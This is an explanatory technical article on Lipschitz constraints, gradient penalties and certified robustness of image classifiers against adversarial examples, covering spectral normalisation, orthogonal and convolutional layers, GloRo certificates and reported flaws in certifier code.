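# Global Lipschitz constraints and local sensitivity penalties in robust training

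## How sensitivity is measured and how it relates to robustness

Lipschitz constraints and gradient penalties are two ways of training a neural network so that a small change to its input does not change its output much. Most of the research on them concerns classifiers. A classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary training raises the score of the correct class on the training data but does not limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. In practice, they can change so fast that a network that labels most test photographs correctly may get all of them wrong after alterations a person would barely notice.

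An altered input of this kind is called an adversarial example. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines the term to require that the altered input is within a stated distance of the original, that a person would put both in the same class, and that the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong. Experimenters seldom ask people to relabel the altered images. Instead, they choose a distance so small that the alteration is unlikely to change the true class.

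Distance depends on a norm, a rule for the length of a vector. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest entry in absolute value. The same change can have very different lengths in the two norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Raising each of them by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the maximum norm and about 0.55 in the Euclidean norm. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) observe in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that attacks limited in the maximum norm change all the pixels slightly, while attacks limited in the Euclidean norm make more localised changes. Work on Lipschitz constraints mostly uses the Euclidean norm.

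### Robust accuracy

Once the norm and distance are fixed, the main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within that distance. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so the computation time can grow very quickly with network size. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball around an input (all the points within the stated distance) for an error. One common attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps towards higher loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, and steps back into the ball whenever it leaves. Attacks can miss errors, so the empirical figure may be too high. Certified robust accuracy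 counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and its certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change, is at least the stated distance. Proofs can fail to cover inputs that are in fact safe, so this figure may be too low. The true value lies between the two, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST*. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate for its mistake, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

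Adversarial training, the best-known defence, is empirical. It searches a ball around each training point for a perturbation with high loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The search is approximate, so the loss it finds may be well below the maximum in the ball, and the training does not guarantee that the network is robust.

### The gradient norm and the two Lipschitz constants

The function f maps an input to a vector of scores. The input gradient of a single score lists how fast that score changes with each input number, and its Euclidean length is the slope in the steepest direction. With several scores, the gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix. The steepest change is then measured by the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Both norms describe f at one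 point and in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of it.

A Lipschitz constant compares pairs of inputs a finite distance apart. For two different inputs u and v, take the ratio

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖,

the change in output per unit of change in input. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of inputs (strictly, the least upper bound). The local Lipschitz constant is the largest value over pairs inside a ball of a given radius around one point, the definition that Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) use in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. Usage varies here. Petersen and Zech state their local theorem with one of the two inputs fixed at the centre of the ball, which can only give a smaller number.

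On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the largest gradient norm in the region, a standard result included in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026). The gradient norm at a data point is therefore a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant around it, and the local constant is a lower bound on the global one, but the three values can be far apart.

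A one-dimensional example shows how much the gradient at a data point, the steepest ratio measured from that point, and the local Lipschitz constant can differ. Suppose f equals −0.5 up to 0.1, rises with slope 50 between 0.1 and 0.12, and equals 0.5 from there on. The data point is 0, and the sign of f decides between two classes. The gradient at 0 is 0. Within a radius of 0.2, the steepest ratio measured from 0 is about 8.3, reached at the top of the ramp, where f has risen by 1 over a distance of 0.12. The local constant over the same ball is 50, because it compares all pairs of inputs, including pairs on the ramp. If the ramp instead runs from 0.1 to 0.101, the local constant rises to 1,000, while the ratio from 0 rises only to 9.9 and the gradient at 0 is still 0.

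The gradient also takes much less computation than the other measures. Exact Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute. Even for a network with fewer than fifty hidden units, *ExLipBaB* (2026), a method for exact computation on piecewise linear networks, took six minutes to find the global constant of 4.23. Computing a local constant instead helps only when the region is small. Restricting the inputs to values between −1 and 1 took 365 seconds and gave the same constant.

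### From sensitivity to a certified radius

A known Lipschitz constant directly gives a certified radius. Let c be the class the network predicts at an input x, and let the margin M be the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. If the global Lipschitz constant is L, adding a perturbation δ to x moves the score vector by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖.

For the prediction to change, the score of some rival class j has to catch up with the score of c. The difference between the two scores starts at M or more and must fall to zero. Taking this difference amounts to multiplying the score vector by a vector with one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose length is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference can therefore change by at most √2 times the distance that the score vector moves, which is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. While that is less than M, no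 rival can catch up. Hence

certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave this form of the certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Any upper bound on L can be used in place of L, but it gives a smaller radius. Luo and colleagues show that the factor √2 becomes 2 when both the perturbations and L are measured in the maximum norm.

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls as much as the rival rises. When the two scores tend to move together, the bound is larger than it needs to be. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) presents a method that estimates the Lipschitz constant of each score difference directly. On a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the √2 bound certified barely one percent of the test images at a radius of 1.58, while the direct method certified a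 substantial share of them.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number k changes the margin to kM and the Lipschitz constant to kL, so k cancels in their ratio. It must cancel because scaling preserves the order of the scores, and therefore every prediction. Dividing all the scores by a thousand, for example, makes a network a thousand times less sensitive but no harder to fool. Chiron and colleagues make this point about temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but doesn't change its robustness.

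The margin matters only relative to the Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues illustrate on a single CIFAR-10 image. They plot the margin around the image for a ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network trained without constraints, and for a 1-Lipschitz network, one built so that its global Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The ResNet starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Its margin is about thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, but its prediction is safe over more than three times the distance. The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on average, so by the same formula its constant L must be at least about 100.

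These distances are for one image, and neither is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even shifting all 3,072 values by one brightness step (1/255) moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.22.

Measured Lipschitz constants should be interpreted relative to the scale of the network's scores. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the largest ratio of output change to input change between each CIFAR-10 test image and any point within 0.031 of it in the maximum norm, then averaged the results. An ordinarily trained network had an average of 425.71 and classified 93.81% of the unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network had an average of 26.23, with 83.51% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.51% empirical robust accuracy. Higher constants clearly accompanied greater vulnerability here, but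 the sixteenfold drop does not measure the gain in robustness, since part of it could come from smaller scores and smaller margins.

The same caution applies to a theorem by Asante and colleagues. They prove that a point can have an arbitrarily large margin and small loss even when the local Lipschitz constant around it is arbitrarily large, so margin and loss at a point do not control sensitivity nearby. But such a point is not necessarily fragile. For example, multiplying the scores of a gently sloping linear classifier by a million can make the margin and local constant very large and the loss very small, but it does not move the decision boundary.

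### Certificates from local constants

The certificate also works with a local constant, but only within the ball where that constant holds. The certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and M / (√2 · L), where L is the local constant, and the ball can be chosen to make the certified radius as large as possible. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a version that uses the largest difference between the gradients of two scores over the ball. When there are two classes and the sign of a single score decides between them, M / (√2 · L) becomes the absolute value of the score divided by L.

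In the example on a line, the score at 0 has size 0.5 and the prediction changes at 0.11.

| Measure of sensitivity | Value | Distance certified around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at 0 | 0 | none |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 50 | 0.01 |
| Local constant, all pairs, radius 0.2 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Local constant, all pairs, radius 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Steepest ratio from 0, radius 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
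| Steepest ratio from 0, radius 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.11 |

The global constant certifies an eleventh of the true distance. Hein and Andriushchenko regard this as normal, because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between the classes, and its global constant reflects only the transitions. However, a straight line through −0.5 at 0 with a slope of about 4.5 puts the boundary in the same place, and its global constant certifies the full 0.11. Global constants do badly on functions that were not designed to keep the constant small, which is a reason to control it during training instead of measuring it afterwards.

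One strategy bounds the global Lipschitz constant by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, for instance by penalising the spectral norms of the weights or by using layers that preserve length. The bound holds at every input, including those outside the training set, and computing a certificate takes one pass through the network. However, it also restricts the slope in places where a steep one would do no harm. The other strategy adds a penalty on the input gradient, evaluated at the training points, to the training loss. Luo and colleagues note that such penalties act more directly on the network's sensitivity, but are often local and can take a lot of computation because they require repeated differentiation. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already warned that the size of a gradient can give a false sense of security. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient at 0 is zero from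 the start, so penalising it there does nothing to move the ramp.

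## Ways to limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole network

Methods that limit the global Lipschitz constant use the layerwise product bound, an upper bound on the network's constant found by multiplying the constants of its layers. For example, if one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W, since b cancels in the difference between two outputs. Common activation functions, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. A network made of these layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz if all its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1. The product bound is often far above the network's true constant, but it takes little computation and can be controlled one layer at a time during training.

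Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they limit a layer through a penalty during training, the formula that produces its weights, or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Some other methods don't limit the layers and instead include the product bound in the loss.

### Penalties on the weights

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, train the network to minimise

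loss + (λ/2) · Σ σ(W)²,

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data, not resistance to attacks. Their argument is that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input. There it acts as a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices with some rows set to zero, and the spectral norm of that matrix is at most the product of the layers' norms. This holds around test inputs as well as training inputs.

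Computing σ(W) exactly after every update would take too long, so Yoshida and Miyato estimate it by power iteration, which most later methods also use. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236, so the estimate should approach 6.708.

1. Start with any vector of length 1, say v = (1, 0). Then Wv = (3, 4), which has length 5. The first estimate is 5.
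2. Multiply the result by the transpose of W, which gives (25, 20), and rescale it to length 1. The new v is about (0.781, 0.625).
3. Now Wv has length 6.672, the second estimate.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives 6.7077. The true value is 6.7082.

Each round multiplies v by WᵀW. This scales the part of v along (1, 1), the direction that W stretches most, by 45 and the part along (1, −1) by only 5, so v turns quickly towards (1, 1).

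Each estimate is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, so it can't exceed the spectral norm, which is the largest possible stretch. The estimates normally approach the spectral norm from below, but they can fail to reach it. Starting from (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction W stretches most, exact arithmetic gives 2.236 in every round, a third of the true value. A random starting vector is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to that direction, but if it is nearly so, the early estimates are poor.

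Yoshida and Miyato ran one round per update, keeping v for the next one. This worked well enough because the weights change little between updates. The penalty reduces only the largest singular value. In the example, a step of size 0.1 lowers it from 6.708 to 6.037 and leaves the other at 2.236. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would shrink both by a tenth. Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking every direction can lose useful information about the input. Their penalty has no target value, so the norms settle where lowering them further would raise the training loss by more than it reduces the penalty.

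Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, do set a target. They penalise the distance between the weight matrix and an orthogonal one:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. For a square W, the penalty is zero exactly when all the singular values equal 1. Minimising it fully after each update would be expensive, so Cisse and colleagues make a single correction:

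W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s of W to (1 + β)s − βs³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. If W has fewer rows than columns, repeating the correction makes the rows orthonormal.

With β = 1/2, this correction is one step of an older algorithm, Björck orthogonalisation. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that the Parseval penalty, with the right step size, therefore amounts to projecting onto the orthogonal matrices but stopping early. With a small β, one correction does little. At β = 0.01, it reduces a singular value of 2 only to 1.94, and the next update for the classification loss may push it back up.

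Björck steps can also diverge. For example, one step turns a singular value of 3 into 9. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), which uses the algorithm to build orthogonal layers, avoids this by first dividing the matrix by its spectral norm. It runs only a few steps per update for most of training and more towards the end.

Parseval networks also change the residual layers, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum x + g(x) can have a constant of 2, and twenty such layers together can reach about a million. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the constant stays at 1. They constrain the last layer only with weight decay, so the bound for the whole network would depend on that layer's norm even if every hidden layer met its limit exactly.

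### Limits built into the layer

A layer can meet its Lipschitz limit by construction if it stores a matrix θ and applies a matrix W, computed from θ by a formula that keeps W within the limit for every θ. The optimiser can then change θ freely.

The simplest such formula is spectral normalisation, W = θ/σ(θ), where σ(θ) is the largest singular value of θ. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* for networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. It sets the largest singular value of W to 1, whereas the earlier penalty only pushes it down. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) divides only when the norm is above a chosen cap c, using W = θ/max(1, σ(θ)/c), and reports faster training. Both methods estimate σ with one round of power iteration per update. The formula is exact,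 but this estimate is slightly too low, so the norm can slightly exceed the limit.

Spectral normalisation divides all the singular values by the same number. In the example they become 1 and 1/3, so the layer shrinks signals along one direction to a third of their length, and a stack of such layers can shrink them much more. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, describe how each 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or reduce the length of the gradient passing backwards through it during training, but never increase it. The network can end up much less steep than its limit allows. Orthogonal layers do not have this problem, because all their singular values equal 1.

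Two common ways to make an orthogonal matrix start from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it only changes its sign. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential then give

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ and W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The exponential is orthogonal because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For 2 × 2 matrices, A contains a single free number a. The exponential then rotates vectors by a radians, and the Cayley transform rotates them by 2·arctan(a) radians. The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse, while the exponential is an infinite series that programs have to cut off.

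Other layers avoid both computations. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of θ:

W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

These almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rely on a theorem by Gershgorin, which implies that D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖Wx‖² is at most ‖x‖² for every x. In the running example, θᵀθ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Both rows sum to 45, so AOL divides by √45, the exact spectral norm of θ, without iteration. For most matrices, it divides by more than necessary and leaves the norm below 1. But if the columns of θ are perpendicular, θᵀθ is diagonal and W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

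Residual layers can also meet the limit without Parseval's averaging. The convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

x − (2/σ(θ)²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) explains the layer as a gradient step on a convex function, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The bound also follows from the Jacobian. At a given input, ReLU keeps some entries and sets the rest to zero, so the Jacobian is I − (2/σ(θ)²) · θᵀSθ, where S is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The eigenvalues of θᵀSθ lie between 0 and σ(θ)², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore never increases the distance between two inputs, and the identity term keeps a direct path for x.

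CPL still needs the spectral norm of θ. SDP-based Lipschitz layers, or SLL (the name refers to semidefinite programming), do without it:

x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b).

Here D is a diagonal matrix of row sums, as in AOL, except that the entry in row i and column j of θᵀθ is weighted by q_j/q_i, where the q are trainable positive numbers. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced these layers and found that spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL all rely on the same condition, that D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalues. Setting every diagonal entry of D to σ(θ)² gives spectral normalisation and CPL, while using the row sums gives AOL and SLL.

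### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. A convolution is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For an image of 32 × 32 positions with 64 numbers (channels) at each, this matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, but the 36,864 weights of a 3 × 3 kernel determine all its entries. Orthogonalising the matrix directly would take a lot of computation and would generally destroy the repeating pattern that makes it a convolution with a small kernel.

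Yoshida and Miyato took an early shortcut, as did Miyato and colleagues. They rearranged the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and limited that matrix's spectral norm. But that norm is not the norm of the convolution. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a norm of 1 as a single-row matrix. Applied to a long constant signal 1, 1, 1, …, the convolution adds three copies of 1/√3 at each position and returns √3, √3, √3, …, so its norm is about 1.73.

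A convolution can have a larger norm than its rearranged kernel because neighbouring windows overlap, so each input number counts several times. Cisse and colleagues prove that for a kernel of width 2k + 1, the norm of the convolution is at most √(2k + 1) times that of the rearranged kernel. In two dimensions, the corresponding factor for a 3 × 3 kernel is 3. Parseval networks divide by this factor, which keeps the norm within the limit but can shrink the signal more than necessary. For example, the kernel (0, 1, 0) copies its input and already has a norm of 1. If it is divided by √3 in each of ten layers, only 1/243 of the signal is left. Li and colleagues conclude that this correction biases networks towards small Lipschitz constants and limits what they can express.

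Miyato and colleagues say in a footnote that a convolution's stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the padding at the edges change its norm only by a predefined constant. But no single constant can convert the norm of the rearranged kernel into the norm of the convolution. The two kernels above both have a rearranged norm of 1, yet with the same stride and padding, one convolution has a norm of about 1.73 and the other has a norm of 1.

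Power iteration can find a convolution's spectral norm without building its full matrix, by alternately applying the convolution and its transpose to an image. This takes longer for larger images, and dividing the weights by the norm still leaves some singular values below 1. Several methods therefore construct orthogonal convolutions directly.

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) builds orthogonal convolutions in the frequency domain. If the image wraps around at the edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. Applying the Cayley transform to each matrix makes the whole convolution orthogonal. But the resulting kernel can be as large as the image, so the layer multiplies in the frequency domain and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse each time it runs, even after training.

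*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (SOC, 2021) approximates the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution by summing a limited number of terms of its series. The paper proves an error bound that falls very fast as terms are added, because its denominator contains a factorial. For a rotation by one radian, stopping after A²/2! gives a matrix that stretches vectors by 12%, but continuing to A⁵/5! reduces this to 0.09%. The original implementation sums the series again for every input, which Brau and colleagues treat as a lasting disadvantage of SOC. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for such layers, shows how to avoid this by convolving the kernel with itself to compute its exponential once for all inputs. The speedup is limited in practice because the resulting kernel is larger and standard software works best with small kernels.

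Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), introduced by Li and colleagues, builds orthogonal convolutions from simple pieces. Each piece splits the vector of channel values at every position into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring position. Moving a part doesn't change its length, and the parts that meet at a position are perpendicular, so the total length stays the same. A K × K kernel combines K − 1 vertical and K − 1 horizontal moves with an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels.

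The number of dimensions in each part is a whole number, which gradual training can't change. The set of orthogonal convolutions therefore consists of many separate regions, and an optimiser that takes small steps stays in the one where it started. For 2 × 2 kernels with n channels, Li and colleagues prove that there are at least 2(n + 1)² regions, or 8,450 for 64 channels. BCOP always splits the channels in half. Li and colleagues show that doubling the channels, which quadruples the parameters, lets this split reproduce every convolution that their construction can build with any split. The construction covers all one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions but only some of the two-dimensional ones.

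### Limits kept by the optimiser

The formulas for orthogonal layers slow down every training step, because each step has to compute W from θ and then backpropagate through that computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by making the orthogonal matrix itself the parameter and changing the optimiser so that each update produces another orthogonal matrix.

An ordinary gradient step X − ηG, where G is the gradient and η the learning rate, would usually destroy orthogonality. The optimiser first removes the part of G that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. From the rest it forms a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and then it updates

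X ← X exp(Δ).

Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so is the product. SOC uses the same property, but it computes the whole weight matrix as an exponential, and A can be large. Here the exponential only has to produce the change from one step to the next, and with learning rates around 0.001, Δ is so small that a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, add one or two more terms for larger updates, and compute the full exponential once the norm reaches 1. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

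The shortest series can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million per update. These errors could build up over many thousands of updates, so at the end of each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It finds this matrix by computing the singular value decomposition of X and setting all the singular values to 1. The decomposition requires a lot of computation, but is done only once per pass.

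The optimiser works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It moves some of the channels one position to the left, others to the right, up or down, and leaves the rest in place, while orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about single-channel convolutions in which the kernel moves one position at a time and the image wraps around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. Orthogonal convolutions that do more than this have to combine channels, as the pieces of BCOP do. LipNeXt mixes the channels, shifts some of them and mixes them back, which moves part of each channel vector to a neighbouring position, just as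 a BCOP piece does.

### Limits that act through the loss

A small Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are small too. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute a certified radius by dividing the margin by √2 times the constant, and they also designed a training loss around this certificate. As Brau and colleagues present it, the loss subtracts an offset from the score of the correct class before the usual classification loss is computed. A typical offset is √2 · L · ε, where L is the bound on the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius to certify. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, L is 4 and ε is 0.5. The offset is 2.83, so the loss treats the example as misclassified by 0.83. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or, if L is computed from the current weights, by lowering L. Only the margin can change if the layers already hold L at 1.

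Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier's output. Their GloRo networks have an additional class that stands for "cannot certify". If j is the class with the highest ordinary score, the score of the additional class is

the largest value, over the other classes i, of y_i + ε · L_ij,

where y_i is the score of class i and L_ij is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of j and i. (A simpler version adds separate bounds for the two scores instead.) This is the highest that any rival could come, relative to class j, within a distance of ε. Suppose class j has a score of 5, its only rival has 2, and L_ij is 4. At ε = 0.5 the additional class gets 4, so the prediction stands and has a certificate. At ε = 1 it gets 6 and wins, and the network declines to answer.

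Training then uses an ordinary classification loss with the additional class always marked as wrong, so the network incurs a high loss on any training image that it misclassifies or can't certify. Leino and colleagues got better results from a version that treats accuracy and certification separately, by adding to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the network's output probabilities with and without the additional class. Neither version fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance, and one of their CIFAR-10 networks finished training with a bound of 15.8 rather than 1.

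The bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms, estimated by power iteration. It is the same for every input, so one computation after training is enough. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a local bound for each image.

### When the guarantee fails

The methods differ in how firmly they hold a layer to its limit.

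| Method | Where the limit acts | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm penalty | Training loss | Only encouraged, with no target value |
| Parseval penalty | Correction after each update | Only encouraged, and only in hidden layers |
| Spectral normalisation, CPL | Layer formula | Exact if the spectral norm is exact; power iteration makes it too loose |
| Björck orthogonalisation, BCOP | Layer formula | Norm at most 1 even if stopped early, provided the first rescaling was sufficient; orthogonal only in the limit |
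| Cayley, AOL, SLL | Layer formula | Exact up to rounding |
| SOC | Layer formula | Exact up to the omitted terms of the series |
| LipNeXt | Optimiser | Exact up to rounding after each correction, with very small errors in between |
| Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo | Training loss | No fixed limit; certificates depend on the computed bound |

A network's certificates can be valid despite errors during training, even if it was trained with only a penalty, as long as a program computes a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the finished weights. Leino and colleagues rely on this to save time, carrying the state of the power iteration over from one training step to the next. They acknowledge that the result may not be an upper bound during training. After training, the iteration has to run until it converges.

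Stopping too early inflates the certificates, because the formula divides by an estimate that is too small. Using the first estimate in the example, 5 instead of 6.708, would make the certified radius 34% too large. Ten layers with the same error would make the product bound about nineteen times too small. The certificates might still be true, since the product usually overstates the network's constant, but they would no longer be proven. The error is larger in CPL, which divides by the square of the norm. An estimate of 5 would allow the supposedly 1-Lipschitz layer to stretch distances by a factor of up to 2.6.

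Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published. The first is in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when it rescales a vector, the code adds 0.000000001 to the vector's length. This makes the estimated norm too low when the weights are very small, but otherwise makes no noticeable difference.

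Tobler and colleagues exploited this flaw by training an ordinary network on MNIST, with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halving the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubling those in the last. The changes cancel out, so the network was still just as easy to fool. But the code now reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

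The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it computes the score of the "cannot certify" class, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it leaves out every class tied for the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain to compare with the predicted one, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three image datasets. The third flaw is that with weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz bound rounds to zero, so the code certifies every prediction.

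An attacker can exploit these flaws only by choosing the network's weights or its inputs. The code was nearly right on networks trained in the normal way. Tobler and colleagues compared it with a replacement they wrote in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about programs. At a radius of 0.3, the replacement certified 95.74% of the predictions on the MNIST test images, and the original code certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 percentage points. The researchers consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified program for certifying predictions in critical applications.

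Gram iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Replacing a matrix M with MᵀM squares its singular values, so the largest accounts for more of the sum. After n replacements, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the bounds after zero, one and two replacements are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083, and the true value is 6.7082. Stopping early makes the certificates smaller, but they remain valid.

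The program also uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals and tracks every error it introduces by shortening the fractions. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. So far the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the constant terms b.

A gap remains even then, because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, while the network in use rounds at every step. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, which trains with reduced precision to save time, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* also acknowledges a mistake in code, as in GloRo's, this time in its earlier implementation of SLL, which was corrected after another researcher wrote in.

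## Why multiplying layer norms overstates the Lipschitz constant

The layerwise product bound comes from applying the definition of a Lipschitz constant once per layer. Let f be one layer and g the next, with constants L_f and L_g. For any two inputs u and v,

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖u − v‖.

Dividing by ‖u − v‖ shows that the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g · L_f. Luo and colleagues prove this for a family of norms, and repeating the step extends the bound to any number of layers.

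The product of two layers' norms is the exact Lipschitz constant only if the first layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor arbitrarily close to its maximum, and the second layer can do the same to the resulting difference. In a deep network, this must happen at every layer for the same pair of inputs. Otherwise the bound is too large, and the certified radii shrink in proportion. For example, a bound 100 times too large makes every radius 100 times too small.

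Kuang, Xu and colleagues prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the bound is exact for almost every square weight matrix followed by an activation function. With ReLU, for example, some input makes every neuron in the layer active, and near that input the layer acts as its full matrix. The overestimate arises when a second matrix follows the activation.

### Small networks with loose bounds

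Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together they multiply both coordinates by 10, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10. Placing a ReLU between them changes neither number. Five such pairs in a row have a bound of 10¹⁰ and a true constant of 10⁵. The bound is loose because consecutive layers stretch different directions the most.

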